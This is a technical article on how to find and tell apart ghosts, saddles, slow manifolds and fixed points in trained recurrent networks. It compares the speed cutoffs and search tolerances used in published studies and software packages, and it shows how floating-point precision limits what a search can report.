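Dinc and colleagues assume that β is not zero, but this follows from their definition of a slow point. The second derivative of q along u is 2γβ = 2r, so r is positive at a minimum where q curves upward in every direction. An analyst can also calculate the delay from the search results, because r is half the curvature of q along u. In Sussillo and Barak's example, the curvature along the diagonal is a/2, so r = a/4, as found earlier.

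Dinc and colleagues state the condition on the other eigenvalues for left eigenvectors perpendicular to v. With asymmetric weights, the other left eigenvectors are generally not perpendicular to v, so the condition as written may apply to none of them. If the term −x₂ in the example above becomes +x₂, the state moves away from the ghost along x₂. The left eigenvector for this growth is (c, 1), which is perpendicular to v only if c = 0, so for any other c the written condition does not exclude this case. The reduction requires all other eigenvalues to have negative real parts, which is also what Dinc and colleagues check in their trained networks.

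A ghost is named for a vanished fixed point, and shifting the network's biases can create such a point. In the form of the network that Sussillo and Barak use, the biases add directly to the velocity F. Subtracting the value of F at the ghost from the biases therefore makes the speed there exactly zero and leaves the Jacobian unchanged. The ghost becomes a fixed point with a single zero eigenvalue and nonzero curvature, which is the point where a saddle and a node merge in a saddle-node bifurcation. So any network with a ghost, as Dinc and colleagues define it, has biases within a distance γ of a saddle-node bifurcation, even if the network never passed through that bifurcation during training.

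### Saddles, repelling minima and slow manifolds

Near a saddle, the delay depends on how closely the state approaches. Suppose the state arrives at a distance ε from the incoming direction. This distance grows at the rate λ of the outgoing direction, so it reaches L after

T = (1/λ) ln(L/ε)

With λ = 0.1, a state takes about 46 time units to reach distance 1 from a starting distance of 10⁻², and about 92 from 10⁻⁴. Each further hundredfold reduction in starting distance adds another 46. For a ghost with r = 0.01, the time depends little on where the state enters. In the normal form with a decaying second variable, a state takes 29.4 time units to reach x = 1 from x = −1, and 30.3 from x = −10. Its starting distance along the second variable has no effect on the time.

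A recorded trajectory may look the same whether it passes a saddle or a ghost. If the saddle's incoming direction also decays at a rate of 0.1, and the state starts at distance 1 along it, then q along the path falls to a minimum of λ²ε and rises again. For ε = 10⁻² the minimum is 10⁻⁴, which is also the value of q at a ghost with r ≈ 0.014. Both recordings show a state that slows down and later speeds up. Minimizing q from the slowest recorded state distinguishes the two, because q falls to zero only in the case of the saddle.

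Minimizing q does not distinguish a ghost from a speed minimum with unstable directions. If the second variable in the normal form grows instead of decaying, so that dy/dt = y, q has the same minimum with the same value r²/2. But a state that enters the slow region at y = 0.01 reaches y = 1 after 4.6 time units. To stay for the ghost's full 29.4 units, it would have to enter within about 10⁻¹³ of y = 0. Such a minimum can serve as a switch for states that arrive on either side of it, but it cannot reliably provide a delay. Partway through training a match-to-sample network, Dinc and colleagues found a minimum that they did not count as a ghost because its Jacobian could have positive eigenvalues. After more training, their search no longer found it.

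On a slow manifold, the near-zero eigenvalues persist along a whole line or surface, and the state drifts along it without a marked bottleneck. The delay is roughly the path length divided by the drift speed, so it is proportional to q^(−1/2), whereas at a ghost it is proportional to q^(−1/4). For example, drifting along a path of length 1 at a speed of 0.01 takes 100 time units, while passing a ghost with the same minimum speed and β = 1 takes about 31. If both speeds fall to a tenth, the times rise to 1,000 and about 99.

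A slow manifold can also contain fixed points. Sussillo and Barak found two on the sheet of the moving-average network. The first attracts along both directions of the sheet, and the second attracts along one direction and repels along the other. These points shape the drift, but the drift over one trial is so small that the sheet can still store a position. A ghost with one slow direction cannot store a position, because it draws all trajectories onto the same path.

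| Slow region | Result of minimizing q | Eigenvalues of the Jacobian | Delay | Effect of the point of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ghost | minimum above zero | one zero, all others negative | π/√r | slight, if the state enters before the bottleneck |
| speed minimum with unstable directions | minimum above zero | one zero, at least one positive | logarithmic in 1/ε, at most about π/√r | strong |
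| neighborhood of a saddle | zero | at least one positive, at least one negative | (1/λ) ln(L/ε) | strong |
| slow manifold | many states with small q, sometimes a few fixed points | one or more near zero along the whole manifold, others negative | length divided by drift speed | sets where the drift begins |

### Chains and cycles of ghosts

Trajectories can pass from one ghost to another. To describe such sequences, Koch and colleagues define a ghost attracting set, a bounded region of the state space in which no trajectory stays forever. The ghost's basin is a larger region around this set, and every trajectory that starts in the basin enters the set. In a ghost channel, trajectories leave one set through a part of its boundary that lies inside the basin of the next. If the exit from the last set leads into the basin of the first, the sets form a ghost cycle.

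Chains of saddles, in which the outgoing direction of each saddle leads to the next, are an older explanation for activity that pauses in one state after another. Koch and colleagues simulated a chain of saddles and a chain of ghosts (a ghost channel) from six starting points, with 30 runs per point, at various noise strengths. Noise scattered the trajectories as they left the saddles, but trajectories in the ghost channel stayed close together even when the noise was stronger.

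They then compared a cycle of three saddles with a cycle of four ghosts. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the saddles so that under weak noise one saddle held the state about as long as one ghost. The period of the saddle cycle was proportional to |ln σ|/λ, where σ is the noise amplitude and λ the growth rate along the outgoing direction. This is the logarithmic law above, with noise setting how close the state passes to the saddle. Stronger noise therefore shortened the saddle cycle, while the mean period of the ghost cycle stayed constant over a wide range of noise amplitudes. Even at amplitudes above 10⁻², the state spent about twice as long at the ghosts as traveling between them.

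Koch and colleagues constructed these examples by hand, but also found ghost channels in models of charge-density waves, climate tipping and cell signaling. Ghost cycles arise when fixed points are about to appear on a limit cycle and end it. The state still circles, but it slows wherever a saddle-node bifurcation is near.

A channel also makes a long delay easier to set. One ghost holds the state for 314 time units when r = 0.0001. Four ghosts in a row give the same total delay with r = 0.0016 each, because each supplies only a quarter of it.

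### Ghosts with more than one slow direction

Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized Saddle-Node Ghosts and Their Composite Structures in Dynamical Systems*, extend the idea of a ghost to mergers with several zero eigenvalues. They classify a saddle-node point as type j,k, where j is the number of directions with zero eigenvalues and k is the number of repelling directions. In the simplest example, j variables each follow the normal form, k variables grow and the others decay. A ghost has the same type as the saddle-node it approaches as the parameters move to the bifurcation. The ordinary ghost has type 1,0. Type 1,1 is a speed minimum with one unstable direction, which Koch and Nandan call a non-attracting ghost and Dinc and colleagues do not call a ghost.

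Ghosts of type 2,0 attract the state and then spread trajectories out again. If two variables independently follow the normal form with r = 0.01, a state that enters at (−1, −0.1) leaves at about (0.1, 1), and one that enters at (−0.1, −1) leaves at about (1, 0.1). Because the exit point depends on the entry point, the state can carry a value through the ghost, as it does on a slow manifold.

Koch and Nandan find this type in a model of two identical neurons, coupled with a strength of 0.1. Just below the threshold for spiking, the system has an attractor, a repeller and two saddles, which all merge at the threshold and leave a two-dimensional ghost. All entries of the Jacobian are zero there, which is the second possibility that Sussillo and Barak list. In a network of the form they study, all entries could be zero only if no unit had an effective connection to any other. A two-dimensional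 ghost in a larger trained network would therefore have strongly negative eigenvalues as well as the two small ones.

Koch and Nandan published a Python package with an algorithm, GhostID, that finds ghosts automatically in a simulated trajectory. It computes q along the trajectory and picks out the local minima. Around each minimum, it takes the stretch of trajectory within a small radius (0.05 by default), checks that the state leaves this neighborhood, and computes the eigenvalues of the Jacobian along the stretch. If at least one eigenvalue rises from negative to positive, the algorithm reports a ghost whose dimension is the number of eigenvalues that do so. Other functions in the package sample many trajectories, record which ghost follows which, and track a ghost while a parameter changes.

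The eigenvalue criterion rests on a conjecture, which Koch and Nandan could not prove, that each slow direction at any ghost has an eigenvalue that passes linearly through zero. For ghosts with one slow direction, the left-eigenvector relation is enough to prove it. The standard formula for a small change in a matrix with a single zero eigenvalue gives an eigenvalue of 2βκ at a displacement κ along u. Since β is positive, this eigenvalue crosses zero from below as κ increases. The formula does not cover ghosts with several slow directions.

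For saddles, Koch and Nandan do have a proof that no eigenvalue's real part changes sign close enough to the saddle. Eigenvalues change continuously with the state, and at a saddle none has a real part of zero. In their tests on a model of corals and algae, a trajectory slowed down twice, and the algorithm rejected the pause near a saddle and accepted the one at a ghost. It also rejected pauses near saddles in a predator-prey model. Finally, it rejected slow drift in the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a simplified description of a spiking neuron in which one variable changes about a hundred times more slowly than the other.

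An optional, more sensitive mode of the algorithm accepts eigenvalues that are small and rising even if they do not cross zero. It produced a false positive on a slow manifold that contains a fixed point exactly at a saddle-node bifurcation. The dimension the algorithm reports can depend on the trajectory. In a model of two interacting climate systems, slowing one system raised a ghost's reported dimension from one to two although no ghosts had merged, partly because trajectories left through a region where a second eigenvalue was positive.

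The method is still largely untried on recurrent networks. The largest system Koch and Nandan analyze is a 12-variable model of gene regulation. They expect noise and rapidly changing inputs to interfere with detection, and they cannot detect ghosts of limit cycles. They also leave open whether their framework applies to ghosts of continuous attractors. Continuous attractors are lines or sheets of fixed points, and slow manifolds in trained networks resemble them.

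### A sequence of tests

An analyst can narrow down the cause of a slow stretch in a trained network in five steps, though each leaves some uncertainty.

Minimizing q from each of the slowest recorded states helps distinguish fixed points from ghosts. The minimization should run in 64-bit arithmetic until q stops falling, which requires a very small tolerance. Sussillo and Barak set theirs to 10⁻³⁰ for two of their networks. If q falls to the level of rounding error, the point is numerically indistinguishable from a fixed point. If q levels off far above that, the point is probably a nonzero speed minimum. In 32-bit arithmetic, a network of 100 units cannot reliably reach values of q much below 10⁻¹³, so a ghost with that q could be mistaken for a fixed point. With β = 1, such a ghost holds the state for about 4,700 time constants.

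The next step is to divide the length of FᵀJ by the speed and compare this ratio with the size of the clearly negative eigenvalues. If the ratio is not close to zero by comparison, the optimizer stopped on a slope of q, which often happens on a slow manifold. If it is, q is stationary at that point, but the point could still be a maximum of q or a saddle between two minima. At a minimum, small displacements in every direction should raise q. The ratio is meaningless at a true fixed point, where F consists of rounding error.

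The remaining eigenvalues distinguish a ghost from a speed minimum that repels nearby states. Dinc and colleagues used them to identify two ghosts in a 100-unit network trained on cue discrimination. At each ghost, one eigenvalue was effectively zero and all others were negative. In a discrete-time network, the eigenvalue to look for is 1 instead of 0, and the others must have a magnitude below 1. Several eigenvalues near zero suggest a slow manifold or a ghost with more than one slow direction. To tell which, the analyst has to check whether they stay near zero at neighboring slow points. Eigenvalues at one point do not determine how far the attraction extends. With asymmetric weights, a displacement can also grow before it decays, even if every eigenvalue is negative, and may carry the state out of the slow region.

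The next step is to run the network without input for much longer than a trial, from the candidate point and from several states close to it. At a ghost, the state leaves after nearly the same delay and in the same direction every time, if it starts before the bottleneck. At a saddle or a repelling minimum, the delay depends on the initial displacement. A state that has not left after 1,000 time constants might be at an attractor, or at a ghost with r below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. A longer run lowers this bound but cannot rule out a ghost. On a slow manifold, the state may drift to a fixed point elsewhere and stop there, so coming to rest does not show that the starting point was fixed. In a simulation with noise, the state can also leave a weak attractor.

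The last step is to change a parameter and see how the delay responds. Biases are convenient because the effect of shifting them follows from the reduction to one dimension. In a network where the biases add directly to the velocity, the analyst can subtract three quarters of F at the speed minimum from them. At a ghost this cuts r to a quarter, so the delay doubles. On a slow manifold with an even drift in the direction of F, it cuts the drift speed to a quarter, so the delay quadruples. Subtracting more than the whole of F should turn a ghost into a pair of fixed points, and the state should then stay instead of passing through. If the biases are inside the tanh, each unit's shift has to be divided by the slope of its tanh, and the prediction becomes approximate. At a saddle F is zero, so this test does not apply. The analyst can instead vary the strength of an input pulse and check whether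 each tenfold reduction in the distance from the incoming direction adds the same amount to the delay.

The predicted ratios are accurate only when the slow region accounts for nearly all of the delay. Drift on a real slow manifold is rarely uniform, so the measured ratio may fall between two and four, and noise can completely hide the dependence on r. A network may also delay its response without any slow region. In the cue-discrimination network of Dinc and colleagues, trajectories for one cue slowed down near a ghost, while those for the other took a curved detour through the state space. Shifting the biases would also change the length of such a detour, but neither ratio applies to it.

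## How a speed threshold decides what is reported

A stopping rule and a cutoff largely determine which states a search returns, and an analyst can test only those states. The stopping rule sets when the optimizer stops trying to lower q, and the cutoff sets which values of q count as slow. Researchers choose both by hand. Their choices range from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻⁴, and the formulas behind these numbers also differ, so one team can report a state as a fixed point that another team would reject.

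### One start, three results

Two independent variables are enough to show the effect of the stopping rule:

dx/dt = −x
dy/dt = −0.01y

Suppose a system's only fixed point is an attractor at the origin, and q = ½(x² + 0.0001y²). A search starts at (1, 1) and lowers q by plain gradient descent with steps of size 1. The first step brings x to zero and leaves y almost unchanged, so q falls to about 0.00005. If the cutoff is 10⁻⁴, the search ends here and returns a slow point about 1 unit from the attractor.

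With a cutoff of 10⁻⁸, the descent has to bring y down to 0.014. Each step shrinks y by one part in ten thousand, so this takes about 43,000 steps. A search that stops after 5,000 steps ends at y ≈ 0.61 with q ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, and the analyst rejects the candidate. A search with unlimited steps and a tolerance near rounding error reaches the origin and returns a fixed point. The same start can therefore lead to a slow point, a rejected candidate or a fixed point, depending on the settings.

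Descent is so slow along y because the curvature of q is the square of the eigenvalue. An eigenvalue a hundred times smaller makes q ten thousand times flatter. Sussillo and Barak gave their optimizer an estimate of this curvature, computed from products of Jacobian entries (the Gauss–Newton approximation). An optimizer that uses this estimate to rescale its steps could solve the example above in one step.

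Even so, flatness was still a problem in the moving-average network. Sussillo and Barak set the tolerance to 10⁻²⁷, allowed 10,000 iterations and kept the best two candidates, whose q ended near 10⁻²¹. That is a million times the tolerance, so by their rule both points would be ghosts. They concede that the points may be ghosts, and attribute the result to the extreme curvature that q can have near a line or sheet of slow points. They call the two points fixed because the difference has no practical effect. At q = 10⁻²¹ and a time constant of one second, the state would need about 700 years to move one unit.

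### Stopping early

A search that stops as soon as q falls below a cutoff c returns the point where each descent crossed c. These points are not minima of q, and their positions depend on where the descents began.

When all of an attractor's eigenvalues are −1, a speed cutoff of c = 10⁻⁴ stops descents 0.014 from the attractor, unless they start closer. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, a descent can stop as far away as √(2c)/|λ|, which is 1.4 for λ = −0.01. Many starts around a single attractor with one such slow direction will therefore produce a line of reported points up to 2.8 units long. Lowering c to 10⁻⁸ reduces the maximum length to 0.028.

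Whether the longer line is an artifact depends on how long the network has to remember, so q alone is not enough to decide it. A state at the end of the line loses 26 percent of its distance from the attractor in 30 time constants and 95 percent in 300. The line is therefore an imprecise but usable memory in a task with short delays and close to useless in one with long delays.

Sussillo and Barak made 200 attempts at each of several cutoffs between 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻⁴ and discarded the attempts that did not get below the cutoff. To show the sheet of the moving-average network, they used points with q up to 10⁻⁴. The chain of linear systems that stood in for the network needed more accurate points, so they collected 2,000 with q just below 10⁻¹⁰. They describe this value as a compromise, because a stricter cutoff improves the linear approximation at each point while a looser one covers more of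 the sheet.

More starts would have produced more slow points in such a collection, so their number is not informative about the network. Counting the isolated fixed points is informative, provided the search has enough starts to find them all.

### Cutoffs in published work

Studies of language networks usually measure time in updates, with one update per word. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, trained small networks to sort spoken requests into seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. They started the search from more than 25,000 visited states, with the input set to zero, and accepted every point with q below 10⁻⁸. They call all of these fixed points, including those where the state still moves very slowly.

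In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, the cutoff on q was 10⁻¹⁰ but hardly mattered. The network had to produce rhythms in four frequency bands, and the search looked for the fixed points at the center of two of these rhythms. For each rhythm, it started from the average activity and from five slightly perturbed copies. All six starts led to the same point, where q was below 10⁻¹⁸.

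A third approach fixes the number of points kept instead of the speed. In *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025) trained networks to remember two stimuli and report the stronger one. They pushed each network's weights toward a connectivity pattern derived from one person's brain scan. For each of the task's two memory delays, they optimized about 1,000 candidate points and kept the 100 slowest. The resulting cutoffs averaged 1.54 × 10⁻⁶ in one delay and 1.33 × 10⁻⁶ in the other.

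Many researchers don't write their own search. Golub and Sussillo published the FixedPointFinder toolbox in 2018. According to its documentation, reproduced in the catalogue entry Ecosyste.ms' *FixedPointFinder*, it works on any differentiable function that maps an input and a state to the next state. Two other packages, rnntoolkit and canns, contain a class of the same name with matching defaults. The search stops when q is below 10⁻¹² at every candidate, when the values of q have stopped changing, or after 5,000 iterations.

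These defaults are stopping rules for the search, but a user can easily mistake them for a cutoff on which points are reported. The rnntoolkit function returns its candidates without checking their q, even if the search ran out of iterations. It removes duplicates and, by default, points far from the starting states, but a candidate with q = 10⁻³ can still appear in the list of "unique fixed points". The canns version adds a final threshold of 10⁻⁸ on q.

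Unfinished searches are likely at rnntoolkit's default learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The default in canns is 1. The optimizer in rnntoolkit, Adam, usually changes each coordinate by no more than the learning rate at each step, so 5,000 steps can move a unit's activity by roughly 0.5, and less if the program lowers the rate along the way. For a tanh unit, whose output ranges from −1 to 1, 0.5 is a quarter of the range. A search that starts further than this from the nearest minimum will stop short of it, and its endpoint will still appear in the output.

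| Source | Formula for q | Stopping rule or cutoff | Network and duration | Movement at that q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sussillo and Barak, flip-flop | ½ Σ Fᵢ² | tolerance 10⁻³⁰ | 1,000 units, pulses at random times | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per time constant |
| Sussillo and Barak, sine wave | ½ Σ Fᵢ² | tolerance 10⁻³⁰ | 200 units, constant input | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per time constant |
| Sussillo and Barak, moving average | ½ Σ Fᵢ² | cutoffs from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴ | 100 units, about 30 time constants | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.014 per time constant |
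| Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues (2024) | ½ Σ (hᵢ − Fᵢ)² | cutoff 10⁻⁸ | 10 or 16 units, one sentence | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per word |
| *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* | Σ (fᵢ − xᵢ)² | cutoff 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 units, 4,500 steps | 10⁻⁵ per step |
| Abulikemu and colleagues | size of the update | slowest 100 of about 1,000 | two memory delays | differs between networks |
| rnntoolkit and canns, defaults | ½ Σ (hᵢ − Fᵢ)² | search stops at 10⁻¹² | any | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per step |

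### Converting between formulas

The values of q in the table aren't on the same scale, because the formula involves four choices. Two of them, whether to include the factor ½ and whether to sum or average over units, are easy to convert. In a network of 256 units, the sum with the ½ is 128 times the average without it, so a cutoff of 10⁻⁸ in the averaged formula of the 2019 sentiment study would correspond to 1.28 × 10⁻⁶ in Sussillo and Barak's formula.

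The length of the time step matters more. One step of a simulation with step Δt moves the state by Δt/τ times the velocity F, so

q of the map = (Δt/τ)² × q of the equation

The networks of Dinc and colleagues use steps of 5 milliseconds and a time constant of 10 milliseconds, so the map gives a value four times smaller. The rhythm-switching networks used steps of 1 millisecond and began training with time constants of 50 milliseconds, so the value is 2,500 times smaller. Their measure also omits the ½ in Sussillo and Barak's formula, so their cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ would correspond to about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ in that formula.

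That conversion is valid only before training, because training gave each unit its own time constant. If two units are equally far from the activity their inputs drive them toward, a unit with a time constant of 5 milliseconds moves ten times as far in one step as a unit with 50, and so contributes a hundred times as much to q. No single factor can therefore convert between the two formulas for these trained networks.

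The last choice is the unit of time for measuring speed. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the speed per millisecond is a tenth of the speed per time constant, and q, which scales with the square of speed, is a hundredth. Software can introduce this difference without the user noticing. BrainPy, a Python library for modeling neural circuits, has a search that excludes points above a threshold, and the user must declare whether the function they supply is a derivative or an update. The two declarations can produce different lists of points for the same network and threshold.

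Abulikemu and colleagues use an energy cutoff of 1.54 × 10⁻⁶, whose meaning depends heavily on the formula for energy. They describe a candidate's energy as its residual motion and search for states where the update ‖h − F(h, u)‖ is minimal. If the energy is the length of the update, a state at the cutoff moves 1.54 × 10⁻⁶ in one step. If it is half the squared length, as in most of the other studies, the state moves 0.0018, more than a thousand times as far.

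Their rule takes 100 points from every network, even one without any truly slow region, so the cutoff also varies from network to network, and no conversion removes this variation. The cutoff was lower in networks with a broader gradient, the property that Abulikemu and colleagues wanted to study (rank correlations were −0.26 and −0.23 in the two delays). They compared the largest eigenvalue at the selected points and concluded that networks with a broader gradient were more stable. Part of that difference could arise because the points from the other networks were further from any fixed point.

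The average energy over all candidates, before the selection, was also lower in networks with a broader gradient, and the correlations were stronger (−0.48 and −0.44). This supports the claim about slowness, though not necessarily the one about eigenvalues. Repeating the eigenvalue comparison with one absolute cutoff would show how much of the result depends on the selection. That cutoff would leave different numbers of points in different networks, so the analyst should report both versions.

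### From speed to drift

A cutoff has a practical meaning only once it becomes a distance. The speed is √(2q), so a state that keeps the same speed for a time T moves by

drift = T√(2q)

At q = 10⁻⁴, the drift over 30 time constants is about 0.42. At 10⁻⁷ it is 0.013, and at 10⁻¹⁰ it is 0.0004. To turn this into a cutoff, let d be the largest drift that leaves the network's answer unchanged, for example a tenth of the distance between two states that the readout must separate. A slow point then works as a memory if

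q ≤ ½(d/T)²

For a map, T is the number of steps and q is computed from the movement per step. The cutoff must be a hundred times lower if the delay is ten times as long or the states are ten times closer together.

Suppose the sheet of the moving-average network is 3 units across, about the extent of the axes in Sussillo and Barak's plots, and the memory may drift by at most one hundredth of that width over 30 time constants. The criterion then requires q ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷. The points plotted at the 10⁻⁴ threshold can have q up to 200 times this limit, so they could drift by as much as a seventh of the sheet's width in the same time. They show where the sheet lies but would not all store a value precisely. The points at 10⁻⁷, from which Sussillo and Barak started their long simulations, meet the limit.

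The network was far more precise than one hundredth of the width, with a mean squared error of around 10⁻⁷, or a typical error of 0.0003 on outputs between −1 and 1. Allowing the same relative drift on a sheet 3 units wide gives a cutoff of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Sussillo and Barak arrived at nearly the same value for the linear chain by weighing accuracy against coverage. The agreement is partly luck, since the width of the sheet is a rough guess and the readout doesn't depend equally on all directions.

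For the intent networks, the criterion is much looser than the published cutoff. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues measured how far the attractors and the saddles with one unstable direction lie from the origin in their projected space. In the network of 10 gated recurrent units, the average distances were 3.72 and 3.43, respectively. If the state may drift by a tenth of the difference, about 0.03, over 20 words, a generous length for a sentence, then q can be as high as about 10⁻⁶. The cutoff of 10⁻⁸ is about a hundred times stricter, so it may exclude points that are indistinguishable from fixed points over the length of any sentence.

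This could bear on their finding that, with seven intents, the final states formed seven clusters but each network they examined had only three to five attractors. A ghost where the state moves by 0.005 per word has q = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. With β = 1, a state takes about 44 words to pass it, longer than a typical request in this dataset. Such a ghost could hold a cluster of final states, but a cutoff of 10⁻⁸ would exclude it from the list.

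A competing explanation requires no ghosts. Each word pushes the state until the sentence ends, so sentences with different intents can leave the state in separate places on the way to a shared attractor. A search that kept the rejected speed minima, with their q values and eigenvalues, would help decide between the two explanations.

The drift formula assumes that the speed stays the same, and the eigenvalues show when it does not. Near a slow point with velocity F, the displacement along a direction with eigenvalue λ after time T is

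F(e^(λT) − 1)/λ

The distance the state moves in time T is close to the drift formula's prediction, FT, when λT is close to zero. It is 1.7 times FT when λT is 1, 6.4 times FT when λT is 3, and only about a third of FT when λT is −3. A cutoff on q therefore also needs a limit on growth, for example that no eigenvalue exceeds 1/T.

In the rhythm-switching network, the time a state takes to leave a fixed point depends more on the growth rate of the instability than on the residual speed. At the fixed point for the beta rhythm, the unstable pair of eigenvalues has a magnitude of 1.008 and a frequency of 27.7 hertz, so displacements grow by a factor of e every 125 steps. If the residual movement lay entirely in the unstable plane, a state at the cutoff would spiral out to a distance of 1 in roughly 1,200 steps, and a state with q = 10⁻¹⁸ would take about 2,400. The second state moves ten thousand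 times more slowly at first but takes only twice as long to leave, and both times are shorter than the 4,500 steps for which the network must hold a rhythm. The network doesn't need a state to stay at the fixed point, and a small q here establishes that the point exists without determining how long a state would stay there.

The drift formula eventually fails at a ghost, even though the relevant eigenvalue is zero, because the state accelerates. A state that starts at the ghost moves by √r tan(√r T)/β in time T. The drift formula, which assumes constant speed, is within 10 percent of this as long as √r T is below 0.5. With q = 10⁻⁴ and β = 1, the state has left after 13 time constants, but the drift formula predicts that it has moved by only 0.42 after 30. The formula is therefore reliable at a ghost only if T is much shorter than the passage time.

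### Minima that move with the coordinates

Using a speed cutoff assumes that the search was run in sensible coordinates. Changing the units of a variable shifts a ghost, as in the last section's two-variable example, and a nonlinear change of variables can remove the speed minimum.

Take the normal form dx/dt = r + x² and describe the same motion by y = exp(kx), where k is a positive constant. The chain rule gives

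dy/dt = k exp(kx)(r + x²)

A fixed point in x is also a fixed point in y, because the added factor k exp(kx) is never zero. The speed minimum is less robust. Setting the derivative of this speed with respect to x to zero gives kx² + 2x + kr = 0, and the solution that corresponds to the minimum is

x = (−1 + √(1 − k²r))/k ≈ −kr/2

The minimum has shifted toward smaller x, where the new factor is smaller. When r exceeds 1/k², which is 0.04 for k = 5, the square root has no real value and the speed in y has no minimum. At r = 0.05, a search in y would not stop at the bottleneck, although the state still takes 12 time units to go from x = −1 to x = 1.

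The travel time is the same in both descriptions, because relabeling the states doesn't change when the network visits them. Close to the bifurcation, the ghost's location is also nearly the same. It shifts by about kr/2, while the bottleneck is about √r wide, so the shift becomes a smaller fraction of that width as r decreases. Ghosts that cause long delays therefore still appear after moderate changes of coordinates, but those that barely slow the state may not.

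In a recurrent network, the analyst can search in terms of each unit's activation x or its firing rate, tanh(x). The velocity of the rate is the velocity of the activation times the slope of the tanh, 1 − tanh²(x). For a single unit, this change of variables gives a k of at most 2 in magnitude, so it shifts a ghost by at most about r.

The difference can be much larger in a network with saturated units. At x = 3 the slope is about 0.01. If one such unit drifts by 0.1 per time constant and all others are still, q is 0.005 when computed from activations and about 5 × 10⁻⁷ when computed from rates. A cutoff of 10⁻⁶ would accept the state using rates and reject it using activations. The rates better reflect what the rest of the network and the readout receive. The activations also determine how long the unit takes to come out of saturation, but in a leaky unit the excess decays quickly. Once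 the input is gone, an activation of 10 decays to 3 in about 1.2 time constants.

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) make this choice harder. Each LSTM unit has a cell state, which can store a value over many steps, and a hidden state, which it passes on to other units. The hidden state is the tanh of the cell state, multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1. FixedPointFinder requires starting values for both states and searches over them together, because the next hidden state depends on both.

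Suppose a cell counts words by adding 0.1 to its state at each one. Once the cell state has reached 3, the hidden state changes by at most 0.001 per word, while the cell state keeps climbing at the same speed. An analyst who plots only hidden states would see the network come to rest, but the combined q stays at 0.005 or above because the cell state is still moving. If the forget gate is nearly open, the count matters, unlike the excess in the leaky unit, because the network needs many steps to undo it.

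True fixed points cause no such disagreement, since the cell states and hidden states are both still. For slow points, q is worth computing separately for each. The drift criterion can then use the coordinates that the readout receives, and a separate check can test whether any remaining movement in the cell states would change a later answer.

### The floor set by arithmetic

Below a certain level, q measures rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, this floor is roughly 10⁻¹³ for 100 units, because adjacent numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If each unit's velocity carries an error of that size, the floor is proportional to the number of units and reaches about 1.8 × 10⁻¹² for 1,000 units. Both rnntoolkit and canns use 32-bit numbers by default, and their stopping value of 10⁻¹² is below the floor for networks of more than about 560 units. In such a network, a search may run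 to its iteration limit even when it has found a fixed point as accurately as the arithmetic allows.

Small time steps raise the floor further. Computing a map's movement means subtracting two nearly equal states, which leaves an error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per unit however short the step is, while the movement shrinks in proportion to Δt/τ. With Δt/τ = 0.02 and 100 units, converting the floor to the continuous equation raises it 2,500 times, to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. A ghost at that level with β = 1 would hold the state for nearly 600 time constants, but the search could not distinguish it from a fixed point. Computing F directly, before multiplying by Δt/τ, avoids this loss.

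The second stopping test in these packages behaves oddly for the same reason. It treats a candidate as converged if q changed by less than 10⁻²⁰ times the learning rate. Near q = 10⁻¹², adjacent 32-bit numbers are about 10⁻¹⁹ apart, so a ghost can pass the test only if its q repeats exactly. In rnntoolkit the search continues until every candidate passes one of the two tests, so a single ghost whose q keeps changing can keep the whole batch running.

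Some programs apply the tolerance to a whole batch at once. renn, a toolkit for reverse-engineering networks, compares the tolerance with the average loss over all candidates. If 999 of 1,000 candidates are at fixed points, the remaining one can still have a loss nearly a thousand times the tolerance when the search stops. renn also returns the squared speed of each point, so the analyst can find the outlier.

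64-bit arithmetic lowers the floor by about seventeen orders of magnitude but doesn't make every tolerance meaningful. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, advises users to keep tolerances well above the relative precision of 64-bit numbers, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and usually above 10⁻¹⁴. It warns that a smaller value effectively disables the stopping condition. Sussillo and Barak used a MATLAB optimizer with a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰.

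Their choice of tolerance still makes sense for fixed points. Floating-point numbers become denser toward zero, so q can fall to about 10⁻³⁰ as the velocity approaches rounding error. At a ghost with q = 10⁻⁴, adjacent 64-bit numbers are about 10⁻²⁰ apart, so the tolerance has no effect. The optimizer then stops for another reason, perhaps because it has used all its iterations, and it may report a failure even though it found the minimum. Sussillo and Barak let the search for fixed points and ghosts run until the optimizer returned success or failure. An analyst who keeps only the successful runs may discard ghosts.

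### Letting the network run

An alternative to minimizing q is to run the network with constant input from states it visits during the task, and measure how far each state moves in a limited time. The threshold is then a distance d and a duration T, which can be chosen to suit the task. If the speed is constant, accepting states that move at most d in time T is equivalent to requiring q ≤ ½(d/T)². If the speed changes, the run also includes acceleration at a ghost and growth near a saddle, which the formula leaves out.

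How long the run should be depends on the question. One trial is long enough to test whether the network can do its task, but the structure behind it shows up in runs of thirty trials or more. In the 1,000-second runs of the moving-average network, which began at slow points with q up to 10⁻⁷, the fastest state would move 0.45 at constant speed. That movement is visible on a sheet a few units wide, whereas the 0.013 it would move in an ordinary trial is not.

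Distance in the full state space can overstate how much drift damages the memory, because some movement doesn't change the output. A better measure is the error of a decoder, a linear map fitted to recover the remembered value from the activity. Sussillo and Barak fitted such decoders to compare the network with its linear chain. An analyst can also apply the decoder as the state drifts and report how long the error stays within what the task permits. This lifetime doesn't depend on the factor ½, the number of units or the choice between activations and rates, as long as the decoder has access to the same information in both cases.

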